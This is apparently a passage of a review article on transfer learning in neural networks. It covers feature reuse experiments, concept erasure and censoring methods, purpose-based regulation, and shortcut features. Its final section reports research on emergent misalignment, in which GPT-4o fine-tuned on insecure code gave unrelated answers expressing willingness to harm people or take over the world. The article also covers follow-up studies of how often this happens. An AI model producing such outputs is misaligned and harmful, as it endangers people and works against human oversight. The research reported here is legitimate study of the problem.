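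Bob did better at low β with convolutional networks, which give him a further advantage because they apply the same filters everywhere. A filter that learns to detect strokes in the left digit also detects them in the right one. Although the labels are independent, the tasks are still related because both involve reading a digit.

Mohamud and Brink don't report how well Bob does with an untrained network. If he still reached 49% and 69% on handwritten digits, Alice's training would have contributed nothing to those scores. For the convolutional network, it would also help to replace the left digits with pictures of something else, such as clothing. If Bob still did better than with an untrained network, he would be benefiting from general-purpose filters; otherwise, the filters would have to be specific to digits.

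The cat-or-dog experiment also lacks an untrained baseline, so we can't tell whether Alice's training on cats and dogs helped Bob at all when he retrained the output layer on 2,296 pictures of coffee and coins. Mohamud and Brink acknowledge that their estimates of how closely the tasks are related are speculative.

### From man-made objects to natural ones

ImageNet's class hierarchy offers a less subjective way to choose dissimilar tasks. *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?* (Yosinski, Clune and colleagues, 2014) used ImageNet to measure transfer layer by layer.

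They first made two similar tasks by splitting ImageNet's 1,000 classes at random into halves, A and B, with about 645,000 images each. Both halves contained several kinds of cat, for example. They trained an eight-layer convolutional network on A, copied its first $n$ layers, froze them, and trained new layers on top to classify B. For comparison, a network trained entirely on B classified 62.5% of images correctly.

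The first two layers transferred almost perfectly. Accuracy dropped slightly when Yosinski and colleagues copied three layers and more when they copied four to seven. To find out why, they also copied layers from a network trained on B and trained new layers on B to replace the rest. Accuracy still fell when they split the network in the middle, especially after the fourth or fifth layer, although the task had not changed. Neighbouring layers had apparently adapted to each other in ways that the new layers could not relearn. This loss had almost disappeared by the sixth and seventh layers, so the drop there came mainly from features that were too specific to A.

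They then made the tasks as different as ImageNet allows, with 551 classes of man-made things in one and 449 classes of natural things in the other. With seven layers copied, accuracy was 25 percentage points below that of a network trained entirely on the target task, compared with 8 points for the random halves. Late layers are therefore more sensitive than early ones to how closely two tasks are related. The tunnel experiments support the same conclusion, at least for networks with narrow training.

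Yosinski and colleagues found that features from the distant task were still better than random ones. Accuracy fell quickly when the first one or two layers had random weights, and was close to guessing with three or more. Random networks did recognise faces and digits well, but ImageNet's photographs are much harder to match by their pixels. A training problem may also partly explain the low accuracy, because the network with three random layers didn't converge, and Yosinski and colleagues suggest that other settings might do much better. The result is good evidence that trained layers are easier for later layers to learn from, but weaker evidence that the random layers had lost the information needed for the task.

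Transfer also helped when they let the copied layers continue learning. Accuracy on the second random half was 1.6 points higher on average than training from scratch, and 2.1 points higher when they copied at least five layers. Extra training time doesn't explain the gain, because copying layers from a network trained on the same half gave almost no improvement. The benefit is small but surprising, since the second task had hundreds of thousands of images of its own.

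### When reused features do harm

Gerace, Saglietti and colleagues (2022), in *Probing transfer learning with a model of synthetic correlated datasets*, built a simplified model in which they could set the relation between two tasks exactly. Each input comes from a short list of hidden numbers, $c$, and the label is the sign of a weighted sum of them. The weights $\theta_t$ for the second task are a mixture of the first task's weights $\theta_s$ and fresh random ones $\tilde\theta$:

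$$\theta_t = q\,\theta_s+\sqrt{1-q^2}\,\tilde\theta.$$

The two tasks have the same labelling rule when $q$ is 1 and unrelated rules when $q$ is 0, although the inputs still come from the same hidden numbers. Separate settings change how the hidden numbers produce the inputs.

They trained a two-layer network on the first task, froze its first layer and retrained the second layer on the second task. The model is solvable in the sense that a formula predicts the error of the reused network. If $r$ is the correlation between the network's score and the true weighted sum, the error rate is

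$$\frac{\arccos r}{\pi},$$

which is 50% when $r$ is 0 and about 14% when it is 0.9. Gerace and colleagues calculated $r$ with a method from statistical physics that is not fully rigorous, but simulations agreed with the results. They still had to train the first network numerically.

Reusing the first layer was better than training a new network from scratch when the second task had few examples or when $q$ was high, but worse when there were many examples and $q$ was low. The trained layer was also usually better than a random first layer, which is a matched untrained baseline. It was worse than the random layer in one region of the results, where the two tasks were too dissimilar and the first task had made the layer too specialised.

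Experiments with real handwritten letters gave similar results. In the first task, the network separated A, B, E and L from C, H, J and S. In the second, F replaced E, and I replaced J. With few examples of the new task, reusing the layer from the first task was up to 15 points more accurate than training from scratch, but training from scratch became more accurate as the number of examples grew.

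Even when two tasks share material, the benefit of transfer can also depend on its direction. When Gerace and colleagues reused a layer trained on the whole alphabet for a task with only some of the letters, the gain was about 10 points with few examples, compared with about 5 in the other direction. A network trained on only some letters may not have learned features needed for the rest.

Tahir, Ganguli and Rotskoff (2024), in *Features are fate*, give an exact formula for networks without non-linear steps. The correct outputs for the two tasks are weighted sums of the same $d$ inputs, with an angle $\theta$ between the two lists of weights. If the first network trains on unlimited data and the second task has $n$ examples with noise variance $\sigma^2$, the expected squared error after retraining only the last layer is

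$$\sin^2\theta+\frac{\sigma^2+\sin^2\theta}{n-2}.$$

Adding training examples shrinks the second term but not the first, which comes from the part of the new task that the frozen features cannot express. The next table shows the error for 500 inputs and $\sigma=0.2$, calculated from this formula and the formula from Tahir and colleagues for training from scratch. Always answering zero would give an error of 1.

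| Method | 50 examples | 250 examples | 1,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reused features, 30° apart | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Reused features, 60° apart | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Reused features, 90° apart | 1.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Training from scratch | 0.90 | 0.54 | 0.04 |

At 60°, the correct outputs for the two tasks have a correlation of 0.5. Reuse is then worth it with 50 examples but not with 250. At 30°, it is still better with 250 but not with 1,000. How closely two tasks must be related therefore depends on how much data the second one has. (The pattern is less tidy near 500 examples, where training from scratch becomes extremely sensitive to noise unless one penalises large weights.)

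Tahir and colleagues assume that the first network starts with weights close to zero, so training leaves its features with only the input direction that the first task needs. These features are useless for a second task at 90° to the first. With larger starting weights, the features could also keep information about other input directions, which the last layer could use for the second task. The starting weights can therefore matter as much as the relation between the tasks.

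Other theoretical work also finds limits to reuse. *Transfer Learning in Infinite Width Feature Learning Networks* (2025) finds that reuse helps most when the tasks are similar and the second has little data, and that learning from scratch can be better when the second task has enough data. *Towards Understanding Feature Learning in Parameter Transfer* (2025) proves that reused weights can do harm when the tasks share only a very weak signal. Training on the first task makes the weights large, and on the second task they amplify noise more than the shared signal.

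### Does similarity predict usefulness?

If we could predict how useful a network's features will be before reusing them, we would save a lot of work. Tahir and colleagues prove that common measures of distance between two datasets need not predict transfer, and argue for comparing features instead. Comparing features could work only if related tasks lead to similar features.

Neural networks trained on one task often seem to learn features useful for unrelated tasks. In *Exploring Causes of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models*, Li, Vu and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of networks on the same pictures of coloured shapes and digits, but with different labels. In the least related pair, one network named the shape and the other the digit. Other pairs shared one attribute, such as colour, and the most closely related pair shared all three. CKA, a measure of how similar two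 networks' representations are, increased with the overlap. However, the number of classes also increased, from 8 or 10 to 800. More classes force a network to keep more features, which might make two networks more alike even if their tasks were no more closely related.

*Studying the Effects of Task Diversity Using Small Mathematical Worlds* (Meng, Yang et al., 2026) trained small transformers to calculate properties of permutations (reorderings of a list of numbers). Pairs of networks trained on mathematically related properties had an average CKA, a measure of how similar their internal representations are, of 0.138, compared with 0.090 for other pairs. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.015), but both scores are low. When each network learned four properties, CKA did not rise steadily with the number of related property pairs between the two networks.

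Their probes for properties outside the training tasks explained 21.5% of the variation in those properties when applied to an untrained network, 20.7% after training on one property and 30.8% after training on eight. On average, then, training on eight properties made the others easier to read from the network, but training on one did not.

In separate experiments with whole numbers, one closely related task made a large difference. After training on eight tasks, including giving the next number, a transformer could learn from twenty examples to give the previous number with 72% accuracy. Without the next-number task, accuracy fell to 17%, although removing it also changed how much training the other tasks received. Meng and colleagues measured CKA on the permutations but not on the whole numbers, so their study can't show whether similarity would have predicted this.

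Gröger, Damjanović and Brbić (2026), in *To Align or Not To Align*, tested whether the similarity between two trained models' representations predicts how well the models work together. For each input, they found the ten nearest neighbours in each representation and measured the overlap, which is the share of neighbours that the two lists have in common. Their full score multiplies the average overlap by an estimate of how much overlap the two kinds of training can support. They compared this score with how well the models worked together after they either trained a small layer to link an image model to a language model or merged the weights of two image classifiers.

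| Measured beforehand | Correlation with success, linking 72 pairs | Correlation with success, merging 392 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.63–0.68 | 0.25 |
| Full neighbour score | 0.90–0.91 | 0.70 |

The overlap alone correlated at 0.84 with success in one of the two linking tests and at 0.67 with success in merging, so most of the improvement over CKA comes from looking at neighbours. This is the best evidence here that similarity can predict usefulness. But it concerns whether two models will work together, and an engineer reusing one model for a new task has no second model to compare it with. Many of the pairs also have a model in common, so they provide less independent evidence than the same number of separate pairs would.

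Most methods for choosing a model to reuse avoid this problem by checking how well its features fit the new task's labels, with mixed results. Singh, Hess and Vanschoren (2025), in *How NOT to benchmark your SITE metric*, tested six of these methods on the standard benchmark, where each method ranks 11 image models for each new dataset. They scored the rankings with a version of Kendall's τ that gives more weight to the best models and equals 1 for a perfect ranking. The best method averaged 0.57, while a single ranking based mostly on model size and used for every dataset averaged 0.91. When Singh and colleagues removed the larger versions of the same architectures, no method was reliable across datasets.

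The original training data also matter. Kazemi, Rezvani and Baktashmotlagh (2025), in *Benchmarking Transferability*, found that one method's average correlation with actual performance fell from 0.562 for models trained on ImageNet to 0.143 for models trained on CIFAR-100. This is a problem for our question because surplus features are most in doubt in narrowly trained networks.

For frozen features, probing for the new task's labels and comparing the result with an untrained baseline is usually simpler. A study could then check whether CKA between networks trained on the two tasks predicts the difference between the probe's result and the baseline. Park's experiment with city networks came close to this test and found only a weak correlation, but it continued training the whole network instead of freezing the features.

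## Can a network be kept from representing what it was not trained for?

Features that help with a second task are sometimes unwelcome. A hospital might want to share representations that reveal a patient's diagnosis but not their age. Engineers can train the network not to represent such an attribute, which is called censoring, or erase the attribute from a finished representation.

### Censoring during training

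Song and Shmatikov tested two kinds of censoring on their seven datasets. In adversarial training, a second network called the discriminator tries to predict the unwanted attribute from the representation, while the main network learns to make it fail. Let $E$ be the layers that turn an input $x$ into a representation $z$, $C$ the layers that predict the label $y$ from $z$, and $D$ the discriminator that predicts the attribute $s$. The objective is

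$$\min_{E,C}\;\max_{D}\;\mathbb{E}\big[\gamma\log p_D(s\mid z)-\log p_C(y\mid z)\big].$$

The discriminator raises the first term by giving the true attribute a high probability. $E$ lowers that term, and $E$ and $C$ together make the correct label more probable. The number $\gamma$ sets how much hiding the attribute matters compared with doing the task.

The other kind of censoring uses an information penalty:

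$$\max\; I(z;y)-\beta\,I(z;x)-\lambda\,I(z;s).$$

The first two terms are the information bottleneck again, and the last charges extra for information about the attribute. That quantity is very hard to compute directly, but since $z$ depends only on $x$,

$$I(z;s)=I(z;x)-I(z;x\mid s).$$

Training can therefore limit the total information in $z$ while rewarding a decoder for rebuilding the input from $z$ and $s$ together. The decoder receives $s$ directly, so $z$ doesn't need to carry it.

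The next table gives percentage accuracies without censoring, with adversarial training, and with the information penalty. Song and Shmatikov did not apply the penalty to the text networks.

| Network's task | Attribute | Attribute accuracy: none / adversarial / penalty | Task accuracy: none / adversarial / penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indoor or outdoor | Scene type | 31.03 / 12.56 / 2.29 | 91.41 / 90.84 / 89.82 |
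| Gender (FaceScrub) | Identity | 33.65 / 30.23 / 10.61 | 98.77 / 97.90 / 97.66 |
| Gender (UTKFace) | Race | 62.18 / 53.28 / 53.30 | 90.38 / 90.15 / 88.15 |
| Mortality risk | Age range | 32.52 / 32.00 / 26.60 | 84.33 / 80.16 / 82.63 |
| Author's age | Author | 38.46 / 34.27 / – | 76.22 / 57.97 / – |
| Review score | Author | 33.09 / 27.32 / – | 57.81 / 56.79 / – |
| Identity (PIPA) | Same photograph | 87.95 / 69.96 / 82.02 | 77.34 / 52.02 / 29.64 |

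The information penalty worked very well on scene type and lowered the main-task score by only 1.6 points. The probe still scored 2.29% on scene type, but the indoor/outdoor label alone would probably allow 2.74%, so the probe seems to have found nothing beyond the label. Identity was harder to remove, as the probe still scored 10.61%, well above the 2.84% that gender alone could give. On PIPA, the penalty ruined performance on the main task and left most of the unwanted information readable.

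Much of the penalty's effect probably came from making the network forget the input in general. Song and Shmatikov set $\lambda$ to a hundredth of $\beta$. Raising $\beta$ made attributes harder to read, but on three datasets raising $\lambda$ had no effect except to stop the network from learning its task. They argue that no known technique can censor an attribute missing from the training data, but the $\beta$ term doesn't need a list of attributes to remove, so it might still make such an attribute harder to read.

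Stronger adversarial training (a higher $\gamma$) didn't help either, and on UTKFace and Yelp it even made the attribute easier to predict. Another processing step partly recovered the censored information, raising the accuracy of predicting race after adversarial training from 53.28% to 59.38%.

### Censoring one layer at a time

A network whose last layer doesn't reveal an attribute may still represent it in earlier layers. Song and Shmatikov censored each layer of the FaceScrub gender network in turn, then reused the network to learn identity from a small dataset. In the next table, the gain is the reused network's accuracy minus that of a network trained from scratch, for whichever of the five layers gave the best result.

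| Censored layer | Gender points lost, $\gamma=0.5$ | Best identity gain, $\gamma=0.5$ | Gender points lost, $\gamma=1$ | Best identity gain, $\gamma=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional 1 | 1.7 | 0.5 | 45.3 | −2.8 |
| Convolutional 2 | 2.9 | 1.0 | 20.3 | −3.3 |
| Convolutional 3 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 45.2 | −2.1 |
| Fully connected 1 | 0.2 | 6.7 | 0.5 | 5.8 |
| Fully connected 2 | none | 7.4 | 0.9 | 5.6 |

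After either fully connected layer was censored, other layers still contained features useful for inferring identity. This is consistent with the CKA comparison, in which the censored and uncensored networks differed most at the censored layer.

The loss of 45 points looks like the price of removing identity from early layers, but it is more likely a failure of training. The uncensored network had an accuracy of 98.77%, so the censored one was right about 53.5% of the time, which is what always guessing the more common gender gives. It had learned nothing useful. With $\gamma=0.5$, censoring the third convolutional layer cost only 0.6 points and removed nearly all the gain. (A probe might still have read identity from that network, since the gain measures only its advantage over fresh training.)

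### Two readouts can disagree about what is gone

Ghorbel and colleagues proposed meta-unlearning, a method for cases where the engineer knows the unwanted task in advance. Training combines steps that lower the loss on the wanted task with steps that raise the loss on the unwanted one. To test the method, they tried to read the unwanted attribute from the network's outputs using a trained classifier and the nearest-reference rule.

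| Wanted task, unwanted task | Network | Wanted task | Unwanted, trained classifier | Unwanted, nearest reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion, identity | Plain convolutional | 94% → 67% | 84% → 12% | 29% → 33% |
| Emotion, identity | MobileNet | 93% → 77% | 65% → 50% | 24% → 23% |
| Gender, ethnicity | Plain convolutional | 87% → 65% | 51% → 15% | 29% → 27% |
| Pneumonia, its type | Plain convolutional | 80.3% → 62.5% | 70.0% → 37.9% | 54.3% → 62.0% |
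| Pneumonia, its type | ResNet-9 | 83.0% → 84.3% | 64.8% → 65.1% | 60.2% → 63.1% |

Unlearning removed most of the identity information from the plain network as measured by the trained classifier, but none as measured by the nearest reference. It also severely impaired emotion recognition. In the ResNet-9 trained on X-rays, the method changed almost nothing.

The plain network's pneumonia result suggests that the information needed to tell viral from bacterial pneumonia was still there, but the classifier was using it backwards. The classifier chose between these two types and was right 37.9% of the time. Reversing all its answers would make it right 62.1% of the time, almost exactly the score of the nearest-reference rule.

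A method that keeps raising a classifier's loss can easily make the classifier systematically wrong instead of uninformed. A classifier with no information about two equally common types does best by giving each a probability of 50%, for a loss of 1 bit. Confident wrong answers have a much higher loss, so raising the loss beyond 1 bit favors them. Adversarial training is less prone to this because its discriminator keeps learning and can reverse its answers.

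Two readouts of the same representation can also give different results when the network was not trained to make either one fail. Suppose one number in a representation is always 0 for people without glasses, and is either 2 or −2, equally often, for people with them. Because its average is 0 in both groups, a linear probe trained on it with cross-entropy can do no better than give everyone the same probability of wearing glasses. A probe that can measure the distance from 0 is right every time.

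### Erasing an attribute afterwards

The glasses example is also the weakness of linear concept erasure, which removes an attribute from a representation without retraining the network. One of the best-known methods is LEACE, published in 2023. It moves the representations so that their average is the same with and without the attribute:

$$\mathbb{E}[z'\mid s=1]=\mathbb{E}[z'\mid s=0].$$

He, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that this guarantees that no linear probe can achieve a lower average loss than a constant guess on the data used to fit the eraser, for cross-entropy or any other convex loss. LEACE rescales the representation so that all directions have equal variance and are uncorrelated, deletes the one direction along which the two averages differ, and reverses the rescaling. No other linear method of this kind meets the condition with a smaller average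 squared change to the representation.

He and colleagues applied LEACE to four vision models, using 85 pairs of attributes from CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces. A linear probe then scored an AUC of exactly 0.50 on the fitting data, as the guarantee requires, and between 0.54 and 0.55 on new faces. A small non-linear network scored between 0.86 and 0.90. LEACE therefore removed nearly all the information a linear probe could use but left most of the information available to a non-linear one.

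*Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) similarly warns that its results show better task performance at the same level of linear leakage, not complete removal. Erasure also doesn't determine what a model will do. *Representation Surgery* (2024) notes that erasure may prevent a language model from distinguishing toxic from harmless text without making it write only harmless text.

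### The cost when task and attribute are related

Equal averages are a bad target when the attribute is correlated with the task. He and colleagues show this with 19,237 chest X-rays from a New Zealand hospital. The task is to detect a collapsed lung, and the unwanted attribute is whether the patient has a chest tube, a common treatment for the condition. About 88% of images with a tube show a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of those without.

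Suppose a linear score for collapsed lungs is higher by $d$ on average when the lung has collapsed, and otherwise takes no account of tubes. Its average is then higher by

$$(0.88-0.11)\,d=0.77\,d$$

among images with tubes. LEACE has to cancel this difference. If it does so by shifting the scores, images with tubes move down by 0.77 of the gap that separates collapsed lungs from healthy ones. A treated patient with a collapsed lung then looks almost healthy to a linear probe.

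After erasure, the AUC of a linear probe for collapsed lungs fell from 0.907 to 0.731, and treated cases became harder to detect than untreated ones. The AUC of a non-linear probe fell by only 0.021. Among patients with the same diagnosis, a reader could still tell which ones had tubes, with an AUC of 0.771.

He and colleagues therefore propose removing only the differences in averages within each diagnosis. This reduced the linear probe's loss from 0.176 to 0.042, and tubes were about as readable within each diagnosis as after LEACE (0.767). The method deliberately keeps any information about tubes that one can infer from the diagnosis.

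If the attribute is independent of the labels, as a task-irrelevant feature is, the two averages of such a score are already equal, so erasing the attribute need not reduce performance. In CelebA, linear probes also lost performance mainly on strongly associated pairs. Erasing surplus features should therefore reduce performance less than erasing features that help to predict the label, at least for a linear probe.

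### Erasing what non-linear probes can read

Non-linear erasers are designed to make the whole distribution of representations the same for every value of the attribute being erased. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, do this gradually. After each step, they measure how well various non-linear probes can predict the attribute and how useful the representation remains for its task. Their method brought the probes' accuracy near chance, while the best earlier methods fell 8 to 14 points short on the same datasets.

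One test tried to erase gender from a model's representations of short biographies while preserving the information needed to predict each person's profession from a list of 28. Erasing gender from the representations of BERT, a language model from 2018, made professions noticeably harder to predict. Professions became only slightly harder to predict when the representations came from the newer DeepSeek-LLM-7B and profession labels guided the erasure. Akbari and colleagues suggest that the loss reflects associations a particular model has learned, not necessarily a link that every model must have.

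Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, reduced the cost further. They train an encoder that turns a representation $x$ into an erased version $z$, and a decoder $d$ that rebuilds $x$ from $z$ and the attribute:

$$\mathcal{L}=\|x-d(z,s)\|^2+\lambda\,\mathrm{HSIC}(z,s).$$

HSIC measures dependence and, with a suitable kernel, is zero only when $z$ and $s$ are independent. As with the information penalty, the decoder is given $s$, so $z$ needs to hold only the remaining information. From BERT representations of biographies, gender could be predicted with about 56% accuracy, close to chance, and profession with about 74%. At a similar level of erasure, Akbari and colleagues' method kept profession accuracy at about 61% with profession labels and 56% without them.

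Simai and colleagues prove that if the decoder is perfect and $z$ is fully independent of the attribute, no non-linear probe can read the attribute from $z$, and $z$ keeps all other information. The proof assumes that everything else in the representation is independent of the attribute, which is unlikely for gender and profession. Training also isn't guaranteed to produce a perfect decoder or full independence, so the 56%, measured with particular probes, doesn't prove that the attribute was removed.

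These erasers also work on a representation the network has already produced. Someone who receives only the erased version may be unable to read gender from it, but the layers that produced the original are unchanged, so the network still represents gender, possibly as well as before.

### Is overlearning intrinsic to some tasks?

Song and Shmatikov suggest that it may not be possible to keep a network from representing what it was not trained for. They write that there may be no set of features from which a network could determine a person's gender but not their race or identity.

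Stadler, Kulynych and colleagues (2024), in *The Fundamental Limits of Least-Privilege Learning*, criticise this claim for generalising from a few censoring methods and a fixed attribute, but prove a related limit. They allow a representation to reveal whatever the label $y$ reveals and ask how much more it gives away. For every possible attribute $s$, they require

$$\frac{\Pr[\text{correct guess of } s \text{ from } z \text{ and } y]}{\Pr[\text{correct guess of } s \text{ from } y]}\le 2^{\gamma}.$$

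Here $\gamma$ is a limit on leakage, not the weight in adversarial training. They prove that if every label has some chance of being correct for every input, a representation that satisfies this limit can't give more than $\gamma$ bits of information about the label. The same limit applies to accuracy. If a representation raises the accuracy of the best guess of the label from 50% to 90%, a factor of 1.8, there must be some attribute that can be guessed more accurately from the representation than from the label alone, by about that factor or more.

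The proof requires uncertain labels. If annotators disagree about whether a face is smiling, for example, a useful representation has to distinguish a clear smile from a doubtful one, which reveals more about the photograph than its single label does. If the photograph fully determines the label, the limit disappears, because the representation can simply be the label.

The theorem also doesn't identify the attribute, which might be something few people would mind revealing, such as how ambiguous the smile is. The theorem therefore doesn't prove that a gender network has to represent race.

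Stadler and colleagues also tested 12 labels on about 13,000 face photographs. For every task, the representation improved guesses about at least one other attribute more than it improved guesses about the task label. When they censored the attribute that leaked most, its leakage fell, but the improvement for another attribute then exceeded the improvement for the task label. Removing a chosen attribute is therefore much easier than removing everything except the label.

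The strong version of the intrinsic claim is probably false for the last layer. A gender network could end in a single number that encodes only gender, and neural collapse brings some classifiers close to that. The claim is more plausible for earlier layers, where gender and identity may depend on the same measurements of a face. But the experiments that censored those layers used one method on one small network, and mild censoring reduced accuracy only slightly. We can't tell from these experiments how well a better method would do, and on the biographies a newer method kept 13 to 18 points more accuracy than an older one, with the same BERT representations and a similar level of erasure.

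### Rules that regulate by purpose

Surplus features complicate laws that depend on the purpose of data or a system. The purpose limitation principle in the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) allows organisations to collect personal data only for specified, explicit and legitimate purposes, and prohibits further processing that is incompatible with those purposes. Song and Shmatikov argue that nobody can list everything a model has learned, and so nobody can disclose it or ask for consent to it. (Consent is only one of the legal grounds the GDPR allows.) They conclude that regulators should concentrate on how people apply models. The principle already fits that approach fairly well, since it restricts what organisations do with data and doesn't require a representation to be useless for other purposes.

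Even if a representation were perfectly censored, the label itself could still reveal a hidden attribute. In the photographs that Stadler and colleagues used, the label "attractive" has a correlation of −0.31 with "male", so someone who agrees to share only the first label also reveals something about the second.

The EU AI Act defines a system's intended purpose as the use its provider intends, including the context and conditions described in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation. Ghorbel and colleagues object that classifying risk by a model's original task assumes that the model is unlikely to have learned another one. They reasonably warn against treating a harmless training task as evidence that a model is harmless. But the Act defines purpose by use, not by everything the model's layers represent, and a company that changes a system's purpose so that the system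 becomes high-risk takes on the provider's obligations.

Enforcement is harder, because someone can read a new attribute from a model's outputs without changing the model or its inputs. An inspector who examined only the training labels would miss this. Probing for a few especially sensitive attributes would help, provided the inspector used both linear and non-linear probes. But only records of how people use the outputs could show whether anyone was reading those attributes.

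## When do such features change what a network does?

A feature affects a network's behaviour only if the network's output depends on it. A probe can find the setting of a photograph in Alice's last layer even if Alice's cat-or-dog answer would be the same without that information. For most of the surplus features described so far, researchers have measured only whether a probe can read them. The output can also come to depend on a feature later, or an existing dependence can start to matter, when someone retrains the output layer, when the data change, or when further training strengthens the feature.

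### Testing whether an output depends on a feature

In the last layer, a feature's effect on the output is easy to calculate. In the earlier example, Alice's output layer gave the number for outdoor scenes a weight of zero, so the setting had no effect on her answer. If the weight were 0.3 instead, and moving the same animal outdoors raised that number by 2, the dog score would rise by 0.6. A probe could read the setting equally well in both cases, so we can't use its accuracy to determine whether the setting affects the answer.

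In earlier layers, the rest of the network transforms the change before it reaches the output, so an experimenter has to alter the representation and run the network. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) does this by removing a property, as in the part-of-speech experiments mentioned earlier. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) sets out the method in four steps, which for Alice's network would be:

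1. Check that a probe can read the setting.
2. Remove the setting from the representation and see whether cat-or-dog accuracy falls.
3. Remove the same amount of random information and see whether accuracy falls less.
4. Put the setting back and see whether accuracy recovers.

The random control is included because almost any damage to a representation can lower accuracy, but it doesn't solve the problem of correlated features. Just as erasing chest tubes made collapsed lungs harder to detect, removing the setting can lower accuracy here even if the output never used it. The opposite error can occur if the removal is incomplete, because the network may keep using what is left and the experimenter may wrongly conclude that the feature was unused. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) cites earlier evidence of both failures.

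Activation patching replaces part of one input's representation with the same part of another's. For example, one could take the part of an outdoor photograph's representation that encodes the setting, insert it into an indoor photograph's representation, and see whether the dog score changes. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), removal tests whether a property matters to the output, while patching tests whether it is enough to produce the behaviour.

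The Othello network passed a test of this general kind, since changing its internal representation of the board changed the moves it predicted. Song and Shmatikov's face experiments did not include one. The more recent work on medical scans and celebrity faces included such a test and found no sign that the networks used the attribute.

### Retraining the output layer

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, studied networks that relied on a shortcut, a feature that usually goes with the right answer but doesn't determine it. Their main example is Waterbirds, a dataset of pictures that combine a bird with a separate background, where the task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. In the standard training set, 4,555 of the 4,795 pictures show a waterbird on water or a landbird on land, so the background alone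 gives the right answer 95% of the time.

The researchers trained networks on several versions of the data, then tested them on ordinary pictures and on pictures of birds against a plain grey background. The next table shows accuracy for the worst-performing group.

| Training pictures | Ordinary backgrounds | Grey backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| 50% with a matching background | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% with a matching background | 73.8% | 93.7% |
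| 100% with a matching background | 38.4% | 94.0% |
| Birds on grey only | 75.2% | 95.5% |

The network trained without any mismatched pictures did very badly on waterbirds over land and landbirds over water. But on grey backgrounds it recognised the birds almost as well as the network trained on balanced pictures.

Kirichenko and colleagues also found that a network's score for a picture was close to the sum of its scores for the bird alone and the background alone. Suppose the bird contributes $+1$ for a waterbird and $-1$ for a landbird, and the background contributes $+1.5$ for water and $-1.5$ for land. A waterbird over land then scores $-0.5$, so the network classifies it as a landbird. The same bird scores $+1$ on a grey background, which contributes nothing. A new output layer can correct the mistake by giving the background less weight, without changing any feature.

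They did this by discarding the output layer and training a new one on a small set with equal numbers of every combination. Accuracy on the worst group rose from 74.9% to 92.9% on Waterbirds, and from 46.9% to 88.3% on a task about celebrities' hair colour, where only 1% of the training pictures showed blond men. Average accuracy, weighted by how common each group was in training, fell by about 4 points on both, because the shortcut helps with typical pictures.

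These networks had already trained on ImageNet, which contains many kinds of bird, so the bird features may not have come from Waterbirds. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore trained smaller networks from scratch on two-part pictures. The top half showed a 0 or a 1, and the bottom half, which determined the label, showed a 7 or a 9, a coat or a dress, or a car or a truck. When the two halves always agreed in training, the networks used only the top and got every picture in the worst group wrong. A new output layer could still recover the bottom half well when it showed digits or clothes, but not when it showed cars or trucks. When the halves disagreed in 1% or 5% of the training pictures, the new layer recovered all three.

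Digits can also be read from networks with random weights, so training might explain little of the success with 7s and 9s, though Kirichenko and colleagues say an additional baseline confirmed that the networks had learned something non-trivial. The failure with cars and trucks is consistent with Hermann and Lampinen's finding that an easy feature can suppress a harder one.

The labels in a bird classifier describe the bird, so the features that represent the bird are not surplus. The experiments are still relevant because they show that the features an output layer uses are a poor guide to the features it could use. Bob relies on this too when he retrains the last layer of Alice's network to predict something she never needed.

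Retraining only the output layer has limits. When shape and texture pointed to different answers, a standard ImageNet network classified by shape 21.4% of the time. Retraining its last layer on pictures without their natural textures raised this to 34.0%, while training a whole network on those pictures gave 81.4%. In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) tested the method on medical data and found that it can improve accuracy on the worst-performing group but remains susceptible to shortcuts.

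### Changing the data

A network's performance can also change while its weights stay the same, if the mix of inputs changes. Suppose a bird classifier is right about 99% of pictures with a matching background and 75% of the rest. If 95% of the pictures match, its overall accuracy is 97.8%, and its dependence on the background looks harmless. If only 50% match, accuracy falls to 87%, and if 5% match, it falls to about 76%.

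Kirichenko and colleagues cite a 2018 case in which networks trained to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays relied on metal tokens in the images that identified the hospital. These tokens help predict pneumonia as long as some hospitals contribute more pneumonia cases than others. They become useless or misleading when the networks read X-rays from elsewhere.

A harmful dependence doesn't have to come from a useful clue. In the two-unit linear network from earlier, training removed the irrelevant input $x_2$ from the output because its variation caused errors. If $x_2$ has variance $\sigma^2$, the gradient on its weights is

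$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial W_2}=\sigma^2\,v\,(v\cdot W_2).$$

If $x_2$ is always zero in the training data, this gradient is zero and the output keeps its random initial dependence on $x_2$, which was 0.5. The network makes no errors on data like its training set, but if $x_2$ later has a variance of 1, the average squared error becomes 0.25, a quarter of the error from always answering zero. So, at least for the output, varying an irrelevant feature independently of the labels during training is safer than never showing it.

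### Strengthening a feature through narrow training

Fine-tuning means training an already trained network further, usually on a much smaller dataset. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, on answers that contained insecure code without mentioning the security flaws. The model then gave disturbing answers to questions unrelated to code, some expressing a willingness to harm people or a wish to take over the world. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

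How often the behaviour appeared depended on the questions asked. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, point out that the original 20% rate came from eight questions that Betley and colleagues had selected afterwards for their interesting answers. The rate on 48 questions fixed in advance was 6%, which is probably a better guide to how widely the behaviour had spread.

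Some control models were trained on secure code, and others on insecure code that the user had requested for educational purposes. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) retested both kinds and found almost no misalignment on the original questions, so neither fine-tuning in general nor flawed code by itself was enough to cause misalignment.

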